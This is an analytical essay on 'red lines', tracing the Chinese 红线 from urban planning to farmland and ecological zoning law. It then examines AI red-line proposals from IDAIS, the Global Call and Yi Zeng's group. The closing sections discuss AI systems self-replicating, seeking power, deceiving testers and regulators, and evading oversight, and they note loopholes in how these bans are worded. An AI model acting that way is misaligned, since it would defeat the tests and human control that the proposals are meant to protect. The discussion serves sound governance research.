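# "Red lines" in Chinese administration and in proposals to ban dangerous AI behaviour

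## What "red line" means in Chinese and in English

A red line (in Chinese 红线, *hóngxiàn*) is a limit that people or organisations must not cross. The Chinese government uses the term for many limits, including a national minimum of 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of farmland. Chinese and Western AI scientists have used it for a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval.

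The farmland minimum is a national total, so a county can lose fields to a motorway without breaching it if enough farmland remains elsewhere. But a single AI system that copied itself without approval would break the rule on copying. Two people can therefore agree that something should be a "red line" and still have different kinds of limit in mind.

The rule on copying comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries on matters their governments also deal with. The scientists can recommend a rule to their governments but cannot commit them to it. In September 2025 a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to reach an international agreement on such prohibitions by the end of 2026.

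### From street plans to national totals

Chinese planners used 红线 before national politicians took it up. In the 2016 book chapter *Strategic Comments and Suggestions on the Red-line State Policy of Ecological Protection*, Fudan University professor Wang Xiangrong traces the word to urban planning, where it meant the boundary of a piece of land.

The road red line (道路红线) shows the original sense. In the Ministry of Construction's *城市规划基本术语标准* (1998), a national standard of city-planning terms, it marks the edges of the land that a plan reserves for a street, including the carriageway, the pavements, and space for pipes, cables and a row of trees. The standard's explanatory notes add that no building or structure may cross the line, though a building may stand further back if the city wants a different streetscape. Planners drawing up a detailed district plan must also fix the position of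 the red lines on its side streets and the coordinates and elevations of control points, which a surveyor can use to check on site whether a wall crosses the line.

Even the road line, which is about as literal as a red line gets, has exceptions. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *Uniform standard for design of civil buildings* (2019) bars balconies, eaves, steps, chimneys and septic tanks from projecting beyond the road line or the edge of the plot, but it exempts arcaded buildings, links between buildings, metro facilities and public pipelines.

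From there, Wang writes, the meaning spread from limits on space to limits on quantity and quality. His table of the red lines then in force shows how far it had gone:

- National water use must stay within 700 billion cubic metres by 2030, which is a ceiling.
- The area of wetland must not fall below 800 million mu by 2020, which is a floor.
- Carbon emissions per unit of GDP must drop by 40 to 45 per cent from their 2005 level by 2020, which is a target.

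It is hard to say what line a country crosses when it misses its carbon target, but by this point 红线 had become a general word for a limit that the state regards as binding. According to Wang, the Party's Central Committee borrowed the word to show how serious it was about protecting the environment. He was unhappy with the result because the forestry, water, marine and environmental authorities had each designated their own red lines, the environment ministry's line did not match the Central Committee's, and at least half a dozen variant names were in use.

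An official glossary supports his point about seriousness. In *三区三线* (2023), the Beijing foreign affairs office (北京外办) explains the "three zones and three lines" of Chinese land-use planning. Planners divide territory into agricultural, ecological and urban zones and draw a control line for each. The lines for farmland and ecological protection are both called 红线 (red lines), while the line around urban development is called a 边界, an ordinary boundary. Judging by the wording, the red lines seem to be distinguished more by the importance of what they protect than by any difference in technique. This would also explain how the word could move so easily from maps to totals and targets.

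### 红线 and 底线

Chinese officials often pair 红线 with 底线 (*dǐxiàn*, bottom line). The Guoyu Cidian, a Mandarin dictionary from Taiwan, defines the term as the furthest limit that someone can tolerate, as reproduced in the online dictionary Zdic (漢典) under *底線*. In its example, management announces that its bottom line on a pay adjustment is five per cent, and the workforce protests at once. Zdic's page for the simplified form, *底线*, includes a text from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike that gives the basic meaning as the lowest limit. In a negotiation the two limits are the same point, since the most a party will concede leaves it with the least it will accept.

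A 底线 is a floor, and in the wage example it is a party's own minimum. A 红线 in the planning sense is a boundary that an authority draws for other people. Roughly, 底线 emphasises what must remain, while 红线 emphasises what nobody may do.

Actual usage is looser than this. The farmland minimum is arithmetically a floor, but the government calls it a red line. Wang describes the ecological protection red line, the boundary of mapped zones in which the state forbids most development, as the "bottom line" of ecological security. *River Ecological Corridor*, a review of how planners manage land along rivers, calls it the "bottom line and lifeline" of national ecological security. Both texts use 红线 for the line on the map and 底线 to express why it matters.

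Translators blur the distinction further. A University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, *red line 底線*, gives 底線, not 红线, as the Chinese for "red line". Its example is foreign minister Wang Yi's warning to the United States about Taiwan in May 2020. The Hong Kong broadcaster Now News reported in Chinese that he had told Washington not to challenge Beijing's 底線, and *Time* magazine reported in English that he had told it not to challenge China's "red line". Someone reading a Chinese statement only in English therefore cannot be sure which Chinese word "red line" translates without checking the original.

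### The warning to another state

English dictionaries help to explain the interpreters' choice. Dictionary.com lists two figurative senses of *red line*. One is a limit that a person cannot pass without suffering bad consequences, and the example given is a chemical attack that could trigger military action. The other, from the Collins dictionary, is a point beyond which a person or group will not negotiate, which is close to the dictionary meaning of 底线.

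The origin of the English expression is less clear. Ben Yagoda, a professor of English and journalism, thinks "red line" adapts the much older "line in the sand", according to the writer Roff Smith, quoted in The Dish's *Where Do Red Lines Come From?* (2013). The story behind the older phrase dates from about 168 BC, when a Roman envoy named Popillius told King Antiochus IV to call off his attack on Alexandria. The king played for time, so Popillius drew a line around him in the sand and demanded an answer before he stepped over it. Dot Wordsworth's *What, exactly, is a ‘red line’?* (2013) considers another candidate, the mark on a gauge that shows the highest safe speed of an engine or aircraft. Figurative use of that image dates from the 1970s, according to the Oxford dictionary. Wordsworth doubts that it explains the diplomatic phrase, because a government that warns another against using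 poison gas is not asking it to slow down.

The diplomatic use is easier to document. In *Red Line*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, Dave Wilton (2003) collected early examples of the phrase as a figurative tripwire. A 1989 newsgroup post described an invisible "red line" that had deterred direct attacks on Christian enclaves in Lebanon. A May 1994 Reuters report used the phrase for the withdrawal of reactor fuel by North Korea without monitoring, which would force Washington to seek sanctions at the United Nations. The North Korean example has all the parts of a diplomatic red line: a state that issues the warning, another state that receives it, a forbidden act and a threatened response.

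Chinese leaders use the term in this way too. After Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, Beijing published a summary that listed four red lines (四条红线) that "must not be challenged": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump*, which quotes the summary, interprets the warning as really meant for Donald Trump, then president-elect. The economist Stephen Roach, in *China's Red Line Inflation Problem* (2026), dates the four warnings to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. He quotes no document from that meeting, so 2024 is the firmer date for the publication of the full list.

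Some of these lines are harder to locate than others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, China wants at the very least to stop the United States from recognising Taiwan diplomatically or supporting its membership of the United Nations, and either step would be easy to identify. The right to development is vaguer. The same analysis concludes that it "likely" refers to American tariffs and export controls, above all those on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which put China at a disadvantage in artificial intelligence. But the United States had imposed many of those measures years before the 2024 summary. On that reading, Washington had already crossed the line when Beijing drew it. The analysis expects Trump to respect none of the four lines, and suggests that they serve other purposes, such as signalling that China will respond sharply to pressure and leaving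 a written record that lets it blame Washington when tensions rise.

Roach objects to the number of warnings. He sets out four conditions for an effective red line. It must be clear which action crosses the line, who decides whether someone has crossed it, and what the response will be. The leader who draws it must also have the domestic backing to carry out that response. Roach's main example of failure is President Barack Obama's warning to Syria's government in August 2012 against using chemical weapons. A year later, after evidence confirmed large sarin attacks near Damascus, Obama consulted Congress and eventually accepted a settlement that Russia had brokered. Roach counts this as a failed test of American credibility.

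Roach sees "red-line inflation" in China's case. At Xi's 2026 summit with Trump in Beijing, his sharpest warning was about Taiwan, and Roach asks how seriously to take the other three lines. If China enforces only the Taiwan line, the rest look like bluff. If it treats all four as non-negotiable, diplomats have little left to discuss, and a compromise on any of them looks like surrender. Roach adds that the United States has also multiplied its red lines and defines them more loosely, but he considers China's problem more serious.

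A reader who replied to Roach's post disagreed, arguing that the four lines are layers of one demand: that the United States accept China as a sovereign system and stop trying to reshape its borders, politics or economy. On this view, it makes no sense to count the lines separately or rank them. This may well be closer to how Beijing thinks about the list, but Roach's conditions still apply. A single demand to respect China's sovereignty is even harder to test against a particular act than four separate warnings are, and the published sentence names no consequence for crossing any of the lines.

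Chinese speakers use "red line" for more than administrative limits, so we can't assume that the term means an administrative limit to Chinese readers and an absolute prohibition to Western ones. Xi's four lines are not administrative, and their form is much more like Obama's warning to Syria than a farmland quota. Nor did the West add the idea of prohibition, since the road red line already imposed a prohibition on builders.

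### Four forms of red line

Sorting red lines by form is more useful than sorting them by language. Four forms matter for comparing Chinese administration with the proposals on AI.

- A quantity, such as the farmland red line of 1.8 billion mu. Officials measure a total and compare it with the figure.
- A mapped zone, such as the land inside the ecological protection red line. Most development is forbidden there, but the rules list some activities that remain lawful.
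- A ban on conduct, such as the rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval. This is a behavioural red line, because it concerns what the system itself does. Other AI red lines concern what people use AI for.
- A warning to another state, such as China's warning to the United States over Taiwan. The state that issues it also judges whether the other side has crossed it, and chooses the response.

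A red line can take more than one form. The farmland red line is a national total and, in the Beijing glossary, also a control line on the map. A government could likewise turn a ban on some AI behaviour into a warning by announcing what it would do if another country's laboratories broke the ban. The label "administrative red line" covers the limits that Chinese authorities set and enforce through planning, permits and inspection. These limits are often quantities or zones, but they can also be rules of conduct, so a ban on self-copying AI fits a domestic use of 红线 that Chinese officials already know.

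## How China's farmland and ecological red lines work

The farmland red line and the ecological protection red line both restrict what local governments can do with land. Officials defend them by pointing to the damage done where boundaries were vague. As the central government launched the ecological line, Xinhua reported that China had more than 10,000 protected natural areas, covering about 18 per cent of the country. According to Xinhua, people often used this land for other purposes because boundaries were unclear and management was weak, in some cases causing severe environmental damage. In the same article, Lu Jun compared the new line to the farmland minimum, which China keeps regardless of other demands on the land.

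Those demands can be hard for a city to refuse. When the environment ministry tried out ecological red lines, it found that land-use plans already allowed development, perhaps an industrial zone or a port, on land it wanted to protect, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's 'ecological red lines' unlikely to protect*. A port brings its city jobs and revenue, while the benefits of an intact wetland go partly to people downstream, who pay the city nothing. A city that weighs each project separately will tend to approve it, so the central government sets a limit that the city cannot change on its own.

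### The farmland floor

Premier Wen Jiabao told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in March 2007 that the country would stick to the red line of 1.8 billion mu of farmland. Dialogue Earth credits this speech with bringing the term to public attention. Because the national total doesn't determine what a particular city may build, the government relies on a replacement rule. Zou Changxin, then deputy head of the environment ministry's Nanjing Institute of Environmental Sciences, told Dialogue Earth that under this rule a builder can use reserved farmland in one place if the loss is made up in another.

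If a city wants to build a factory district on 1,000 mu of farmland (about 67 hectares), it has to supply 1,000 mu of new farmland elsewhere, for instance by clearing an abandoned village and ploughing the site. This keeps the national total unchanged. Without replacement, one such project would reduce the total by less than a millionth of the 1.8 billion mu floor, too little to notice, but ten thousand would take 10 million mu, a little over half a per cent of the floor. The rule makes each city replace the farmland it uses even when the national total is in no danger of falling below the floor.

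That sum leaves out how much the land can grow. Suppose, using invented yields, that the old fields produced 500 kilograms of grain per mu each year and the new ones produce 300. The city still has its 1,000 mu, but its annual harvest has dropped from 500 tonnes to 300, and it would need about 1,667 mu of the poorer land to match the old harvest. The replacement land could also be better than the original, but that seems less likely, since land that nobody farms has usually been left unfarmed for a reason, and towns often grew up on fertile, well-watered plains.

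Chinese lawmakers recognise that protecting the area of farmland is not enough. When Shen Chunyao, the head of the legislature's legal affairs commission, explained the first draft of the new Ecological and Environmental Code in April 2025, he said that farmland should not shrink in area, that its quality should rise and that its ecological functions should remain stable. Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature, repeated the commitment to protect quantity, quality and ecology together when he explained the final draft in March 2026. Both explanations also call for special protection of "permanent basic farmland", a state-designated category within the total. However, a count in mu can verify only the aim on area, and neither explanation adds a soil-quality figure to the 1.8 billion mu target.

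### Numbers and ecological functions

Zou distinguished quantitative red lines, such as the one for farmland, from qualitative ones, for which replacement makes no sense. If a project wipes out an endangered species that a red line protects, for example, nobody can make up the loss elsewhere. The water ministry's line at the time covered how much water people extracted and how efficiently they used it, and the forestry authorities' line covered the extent and volume of forest. The environment ministry's ecological line required that the protected area not shrink, that its environmental functions not weaken, and that the nature of the protection not change.

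Of the three conditions Zou gave for China's ecological red lines, only the one on area is a numerical limit, although people sometimes describe the red lines as a whole that way. The policy was unfinished when Zou gave them, but the Ministry of Ecology and Environment later wrote the same three conditions into its trial measures for supervising the ecological protection red line.

The other two conditions matter because land can lose most of its ecological value without shrinking. If a company replaces a mixed forest with a single fast-growing species, the wooded area stays the same, and an official who compared only the areas would find nothing wrong. Detecting the damage is much harder than measuring area, because officials need to know how the forest functioned before, such as how much soil it held or which animals lived in it, and then measure again.

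Zou's labels are slightly misleading, since both kinds of line involve measurement. His distinction is more useful for explaining whether a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. The farmland rule allows this between counties, while the ecological line is supposed to protect a particular wetland or forest for what it does in that location.

### From proposal to map

The State Council, China's cabinet, proposed ecological red lines in 2011. Departments then worked with rival versions of them for several years.

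Existing reserve maps were a poor starting point for drawing the red lines. In 2012 China had 363 national nature reserves, covering about 9 per cent of its territory, and 2,306 provincial reserves covering another 5 per cent. Zou told Dialogue Earth that many of their boundaries had no scientific basis, because the people who drew them had enlarged the reserves in the hope of attracting more funding. The reserves then had too few staff and too little money to protect all that land. Zou wanted clear definitions and markers on the ground, so that everyone would know where the line was.

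China's central authorities issued a guideline on ecological red lines on 7 February 2017, according to Xinhua's *China to complete drawing ecological 'red line' by 2020* (2017). UNEP's *Some opinions on delimiting and strictly guarding the red line of ecological protection* summarises the deadlines. Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and the provinces along the Yangtze had to draw their lines by the end of 2017, and the other provinces by the end of 2018. The country had to finish delineating and surveying the whole line by the end of 2020.

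Drawing the line took several steps:

1. The environment ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, worked out the overall design. UNEP's *Guidelines on delimitation of ecological protection red line* describes their job as deciding which wetlands, grasslands, forests and other ecosystems needed protection, guiding each region and coordinating lines that crossed provincial borders.
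2. Provinces identified the land. Xinhua's *China draws red line around vital ecospace* (2017) lists areas that conserve soil and water, hold back wind and sand or support biodiversity, along with fragile areas prone to erosion, desertification or salinisation.
3. The State Council approved each province's line, and the provincial government then issued it. UNEP's *Several Opinions on Delineating and Strictly Observing the Ecological Protection Red Lines* makes this part of the definition, so a boundary that a province has drawn without central approval does not count.
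4. Governments at each level passed the approved data upwards into a single national planning map, and local planners had to copy the line into their own detailed plans.

Gao Jixi, who led the ministry's expert group on the subject, had expected the provincial level to be relatively easy and the city and county levels to take longer. In March 2023 Premier Li Keqiang said in his government work report to the legislature that China had fully drawn the red lines for farmland, permanent basic farmland and ecological protection, as well as the boundaries for urban development.

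Officials reported in 2022 that the ecological zones covered nearly a third of China's land. Planners had expected at least 25 per cent, and Xinhua had earlier put protected areas at 18 per cent. Much of the zoned land must therefore lie outside those protected areas, in places where people already live, farm, cut timber or hold mining rights.

Li Defeng's master's thesis in law at Liaoning University, *On the Legal Issues of Ecological Protection Red-line* (2023), argues that authorities planned the farmland, ecological and urban lines separately and without enough coordination. When they combined the maps, some land fell under two sets of rules. He proposes that urban boundaries should always give way to the ecological line, while how to resolve conflicts with permanent basic farmland should depend on the type of ecological zone. A master's thesis carries limited weight, but it is easy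 to see how the rules could conflict if officials had to keep a field in cultivation and also protect the marsh it was draining.

### What people may do inside the zones

The main rules are in a trial notice that the Ministry of Natural Resources, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment and the National Forestry and Grassland Administration issued on 16 August 2022. Provinces have since added their own detail. The restrictions have two levels of strictness.

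The stricter rules impose a near-total ban on human activity in the core areas of nature reserves and other formally protected sites. Inner Mongolia's 2023 rules forbid it "in principle" (原则上), as do Beijing's and Shanghai's 2025 rules. In Chinese regulations the phrase usually means that exceptions exist, and Beijing's rules make this explicit by adding that national provisions may differ.

In the rest of the zone, the 2022 notice bans construction for development or production. It then allows ten kinds of "limited human activity", provided that they do no damage to ecological functions:

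- patrols, law enforcement, research, surveying, disaster relief, epidemic control and military activity
- farming, grazing and fishing by existing residents and other rights holders, as long as they do not expand their built-up land, farmland, fish farms or grazing intensity
- approved archaeology, fossil excavation, specimen collection and work on cultural relics
- the tending and felling of commercial plantations, and the replacement of tree species to improve a forest
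- moderate tourism and public education, with the facilities they need
- roads and other linear infrastructure, communications, flood defences, water supply and shipping, where the work is necessary and cannot avoid the zone
- geological surveys and certain kinds of mining
- ecological restoration
- clearance and engineering work along the national border
- anything else that laws and regulations permit

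The last item leaves the list open, and several of the others are broader than they first appear. Beijing counts houses, schools, clinics and village cemeteries among the facilities that residents may need. Its tourism category covers boardwalks, viewing platforms and "ecological" car parks, and Shanghai's includes cable cars. But residents may only keep the fields they have, not clear more, so a city cannot count on them to turn protected forest into its 1,000 mu of replacement farmland.

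The procedure depends on what someone wants to build. For example, a Beijing district might plan a road across a protected hillside, outside any core area, on land it would first have to convert from farming or forestry. The district has to show why it needs the road, whether the road could avoid the protected zone, which permitted category it falls into, how much land it would take inside the zone, and how the builders would limit the damage. District departments and outside experts review the case, and then the municipal planning commission organises a joint review with other city authorities, including environment and forestry. If the road passes, the city government issues an opinion that it counts as a permitted activity, which the district attaches to its application to convert the land.

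Smaller projects go through a simpler procedure. In Shanghai, people repairing an existing facility on land already in use can apply to the district, and those planning a survey, rescue or archaeological dig that involves no construction only have to inform the district environment department. This seems sensible, since a rescue team should not need a panel of experts. But it also makes the strictness of the line depend heavily on how officials classify a project, and terms such as "moderate" tourism or a road that "cannot avoid" the zone leave them much room for judgment.

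### Mining and major projects

Mining gets the most detailed treatment in the notice, and the rules differ by mineral:

- For uranium, companies can register rights both to explore and to mine.
- Oil and gas companies with existing extraction rights can continue if they do not take more land or sea. Those with existing exploration rights can keep exploring, and if they find reserves worth extracting, officials can take the affected surface out of the red line.
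- Existing mineral-water and geothermal operations can continue within their approved output, without new production facilities.
- For a group of strategic minerals that includes copper, nickel, lithium, cobalt and the heavier rare earths, companies can explore under old or new rights. They can go on to mine if the country has a strategic need.

All of these operations must reduce their ecological effects and follow rules on "green" exploration and restoration. But a new copper mine doesn't seem to fit under a heading that permits only activities harmless to ecological functions. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted the minerals and found it simpler to list mining as a permitted activity than to admit a direct exception to the ban.

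The notice also allows major national projects to occupy land in the zone, even though they are not on the list of limited activities. A project qualifies if, for example, it is named in a document or an approved plan from the Party's Central Committee or the State Council, or if the Central Military Commission has approved it. Transport and water schemes qualify if a national plan specifies them, and power grids, pipelines, hydropower stations, nuclear plants and mines qualify under similar conditions. Infrastructure also qualifies if the State Council's investment department has confirmed that it serves major central decisions.

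A qualifying project still needs permission. The provincial government has to certify that the project cannot avoid the zone, explain why it needs the land and set out how it will limit the damage. The Ministry of Natural Resources does a preliminary check before the application goes to the State Council. The project also needs an environmental impact assessment. Shanghai has added reviews by experts and several city departments at the first stage, with the option of a site visit later.

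Only projects with central government backing may apply. A hydropower station in a national plan is eligible, while an identical station that only the county government wants is not. This fits the original argument for red lines quite well, because the rules were meant to restrain local governments and they leave the central government free to act. The exemption weakens protection for ecosystems, however, because a dam does the same flooding whichever level of government backs it.

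Uses that predate a red line are phased out gradually. Provinces must draw up plans to end mining rights that no longer fit the rules, with a timetable, compensation and restoration. Scattered hydropower, wind and solar installations may keep running but cannot expand, and their builders must restore the site when the project's term ends.

### How land leaves the zones

Officials can also move the line itself. *China to Strengthen Management of Ecological Conservation Red Lines* (Li Linxu, 2022) reports the official position that nobody may adjust the lines arbitrarily without approval. The notice sets out several ways to get that approval, and Inner Mongolia's rules explain three of them more fully.

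| Reason for moving the line | Who moves it |
| --- | --- |
| A five-yearly assessment of the land-use plan, together with monitoring of ecological conditions | The province drafts a partial adjustment, and the State Council approves it with the revised plan |
| A change to the boundary of a nature reserve or other protected site | The provincial natural resources department redraws the line to match the approved boundary |
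| Oil or gas extraction under an existing exploration right | The provincial department works out with other agencies which land or sea the operation needs, and takes it out of the zone |
| A major national project that reclaims land from the sea or takes over an island | The province submits a new line along with the application to use the sea or the island, and the State Council decides on both |

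The five-yearly assessment is the least surprising of these routes, because ecological conditions change and early maps contain mistakes. A line that nobody could correct would eventually protect the wrong land. The oil and gas route instead allows the line to be redrawn because something valuable has been discovered. In Inner Mongolia, the local government tells the regional authorities which area it wants to remove, and the regional natural resources department consults other agencies and experts before changing the map. If the area includes part of a nature reserve, the company also needs an approved change to the reserve.

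The zone's official area is an imperfect measure of how much land remains protected, because some mines can operate inside the zone and others have to leave it. A uranium mine inside the line leaves the area unchanged, whereas an oil field reduces it, even if the two cause similar damage.

The procedures also complicate Zou's contrast with farmland. He presented the farmland line as the flexible one because builders can trade one field for another, but they must replace the farmland they take. The 2022 notice does not require anyone to add an equal area of forest or wetland when a major project occupies part of the ecological zone or an oil field is withdrawn from it. The ministry's condition that the area must not shrink should push officials to find new land, though the notice does not explain how to reconcile that condition with these withdrawals.

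In his thesis, Li Defeng makes a different criticism of the adjustment system, arguing that local governments lack a proper mechanism for balancing the stability of the line against the need to change it. That overstates the gap, given the procedures in the notice, but most of them apply to particular events, such as an oil find or a new reserve boundary. A county that discovers a mistake in its map may have to wait for the next assessment.

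### The 2026 Code

Ecological red lines entered national law through a revision of the Environmental Protection Law. The legislature replaced that law and nine others with the Ecological and Environmental Code, which it passed on 12 March 2026 and which took effect on 15 August. The Land Administration Law, which contains much of the detail on farmland, remains in force.

Article 59 of the Code requires land-use plans to mark out farmland, permanent basic farmland, the ecological protection red line and urban development boundaries. Article 60 directs the state to give priority to areas that have extremely important ecological functions or are extremely sensitive or fragile. Provinces must supervise human activity inside the line and regularly assess how well the protection is working.

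Article 60 also requires anyone who exploits natural resources, or builds something that affects the environment, to respect the red line and cause no ecological damage. Read literally, this is stricter than the 2022 notice, under which mines and major projects only have to reduce their effects. The article lists no exceptions, so officials still have to look for them in more detailed rules such as Beijing's, which run for five years, though any new law that conflicts with them overrides them. Someone could now argue that a permitted mine breaches the Code if it damages the habitat around it. It is hard to predict whether an agency or a court would accept that argument, since the Code also allows for other laws on natural resources.

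Article 67 distinguishes three Chinese terms much more clearly than ordinary official usage does. It requires local environmental zoning plans to apply the ecological protection *red line* (红线), which is a zone; the environmental quality *bottom line* (底线), which is a minimum standard; and the *upper limit* on resource use (上线), which is a ceiling. The plans then list which activities each area may accept, and the article bans production or construction that breaks the list.

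Article 113 provides for compensation to regions, organisations and individuals that protect land inside ecological red lines and other important areas. When the central government distributes money to regions with key ecological functions, it must give more support to those where red lines cover a higher share of the land. A county that gives up a port may therefore be compensated, but the article sets no rate, so the payment could be much smaller than what the county would have earned from the port.

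### Evidence of ecological effects

Claims about what the lines have achieved are often stronger than the evidence for them. In *Acta Ecologica Sinica*, Wang Zhibin and Shen Zhenyao (2025) reviewed China's system of ecological protection and concluded that planning ecological, agricultural and urban space together had fundamentally solved the problem of encroachment on ecological land. Their argument is about how the institutions are designed, and it gives good reason to expect less encroachment, because a city can no longer treat unzoned land as available for building. However, the rules can still fail in practice, even if they are well designed.

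The government's own figures, if accurate, show large environmental improvements. In March 2023, Li Keqiang reported that forest cover was 24 per cent and that more than 50 per cent of wetlands were under protection. Over the previous five years, he said, the area suffering from soil erosion had fallen by a net 106,000 square kilometres, desertified land by 38,000 and sandy land by 33,000.

It is much less clear how much the red lines contributed to these changes. The figures compare the whole country at two dates and do not separate land inside the zones from land outside. Provinces were still drawing and revising their lines for much of the period, and the ministries issued their detailed notice on permitted activities only in August 2022. Li's report also mentioned major restoration projects and a ten-year fishing ban on the Yangtze. Tree planting or a wet year could reduce erosion even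 without the red lines.

A more convincing study would compare land inside the zones with similar land outside, before and after the line came into force. Most of the difficulty would be in finding similar land. Provinces picked land for its ecological importance or fragility, and a steep, remote forest might have stayed undeveloped anyway. Researchers who compared that forest with the edge of a growing city would overstate the red line's effect, because the terrain and remoteness also discourage building. Displaced development could mislead them too. If a factory moves from just inside the line to just outside, the protected land looks better and the comparison land looks worse, although the region has lost the same amount of habitat.

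## Red lines as bans in the scientists' statement and the Global Call

The scientists who want to ban certain kinds of AI reason much as Zou Changxin did about endangered species. They think some harms from AI would be permanent, so governments have to set the limit in advance, and developers have to show that a system will stay within the limit before they release it or, in some cases, before they build it.

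In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, supporters of the Global Call argue that fines, liability and criminal charges can deal with some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A company is fined after the harm has happened, and the fine makes other companies take more care. If people had permanently lost control of an AI system, courts might no longer be able to enforce a fine. In the Global Call's 2025 launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that people sometimes learned about the dangers of earlier technologies the hard way, but with AI they may not get the chance to learn from their mistakes.

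Another version of the argument rests on uncertainty. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, appealed to the precautionary principle. He said that nobody knows how general-purpose AI will develop and the stakes are high, so countries urgently need to agree on which risks they may find intolerable. The advantage of this argument is that nobody has to prove a catastrophe is likely. But governments also need a list of what to ban, which precaution alone doesn't provide.

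### The five lines of the Beijing statement

IDAIS produced such a list at its second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, which the signatories intended to extend at later meetings. All five describe what "no AI system" should do or be able to do, but they forbid different kinds of things.

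| Red line | What it forbids | Kind of limit | Qualifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Being able to copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, without a person's approval and help | Capability | "explicit", "similar or greater" |
| Power seeking | Acting to gain too much power and influence | Action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Making people much better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention | Mainly an effect | "substantially" |
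| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out a damaging attack on its own | Capability, defined by its effect | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Being able to mislead designers or regulators about the other four lines | Capability, defined by its effect | "consistently" |

The red line on replication is a permit rule. A company may let a system copy itself a thousand times or train a more powerful successor, as long as a person explicitly approves and assists. This is closer to Beijing's procedure for building a road across a protected hillside than to an absolute ban, but Beijing's rules specify which officials review the road and who signs the opinion. The statement does not specify whether a regulator, a laboratory employee or the system's user must give approval. An engineer who approved every proposal without reading it would seem to satisfy the approval requirement.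 The person must also assist in the work, but it is unclear how much.

The main problem with the power-seeking line is the word "unduly", which implies that some gains in power are acceptable. An AI system becomes more powerful when it obtains extra computing power to finish a job for its user, and perhaps also when it gives a persuasive answer. The OECD article raises both cases and suggests a more precise ban on actions that leave a system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That ban would be easier to test, but it would also forbid obtaining the extra computing power if the gain were large enough, even when the user had asked for it.

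In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues concede that a ban on advice that helps people make weapons is difficult to define, because the advice's effect depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A page that teaches an experienced virologist nothing might take a beginner much closer to a weapon. The weapons line's reference to the two weapons conventions is also odd, since those treaties bind states. The signatories presumably meant that an AI system should not do, or help anyone else to do, what the treaties prohibit.

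The cyberattack line forbids the ability to attack, so a system could cross it without having attacked anyone. The line covers only attacks that the system carries out autonomously, which leaves out attacks in which a criminal uses AI but directs each step himself. It also gives no figure for "serious" financial losses.

The deception line covers only what a system leads its designers and regulators to believe about the other four lines, so a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it. It seems meant to protect the tests, since nobody can rely on their results if a system can fool its testers about whether it can copy itself. However, the word "consistently" leaves a gap. A system that fooled its testers only once, on the test that decided its release, would appear to comply.

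### How the scientists would enforce the lines

The statement also contains a roadmap, which relies heavily on regulators. If a company planned to train a very large model, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company registers the training run with its own government, because the run exceeds a set threshold of computing power or capability. Registration tells the government which advanced systems exist on its territory and gives it the means to stop the dangerous ones from spreading or operating.
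2. The company demonstrates that the model will not cross the red lines. The burden of proof falls on the developer, who can use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.
3. The government applies requirements that match a global standard, and an international audit checks whether its regulations are good enough.
4. If the regulations pass, the country's developers can sell abroad. If they fail, the developers lose access to global markets.

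The audit examines a country's regulations, so a careful developer in a lax country would be shut out along with the careless ones. This may be deliberate, since it gives the careful developer a reason to press its government for better rules. The signatories expected the arrangement to prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breaches the lines, which seems optimistic. The threat of losing foreign customers would do little to deter an army that builds a system for its own use, or a developer that puts its model online for anyone to download. The United States and China also have home markets large enough to support a developer without exports.

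The roadmap gives no figures for the thresholds and does not name the body that would run the audit. It calls for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

### Yi Zeng's alternative

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, criticise the Beijing list as "somewhat ad hoc". They accept that the statement was a first step, but they want a theory of why these lines belong on the list and others do not. Yi Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, both in Beijing.

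Their model divides an AI catastrophe into three stages. Something triggers a failure, the system starts to harm people, and the harm escalates until it threatens human existence. Regulators can therefore filter out dangerous triggers, react quickly when a system fails, or put obstacles between the failure and the disaster. The paper proposes four red lines:

- AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight. If people know what a system is doing, they can react quickly when it fails.
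- AI must not help anyone carry out intentional actions against large numbers of people without their consent. This removes some of the worst triggers, such as a person who takes control of every self-driving car and decides to cause chaos.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental management unless human operators authorise it. A system could distribute electricity according to preset criteria, for example, but could not rewrite the criteria. This makes it harder for a failure to spread.
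- AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or have no clear benefit for it, such as weapons of mass destruction.

The paper derives the first three of these from the stages of its model, but not the ban on independent research, which looks about as ad hoc as the lines it criticises. The paper also claims that its framework can accommodate all five IDAIS lines, and it places weapons under the research ban. They fit poorly there, because IDAIS was worried about AI that helps people design weapons, and a system that answers a terrorist's questions is not doing independent research. The ban on helping with mass actions would cover that case much better, although the paper presents it as a new line that IDAIS had not addressed.

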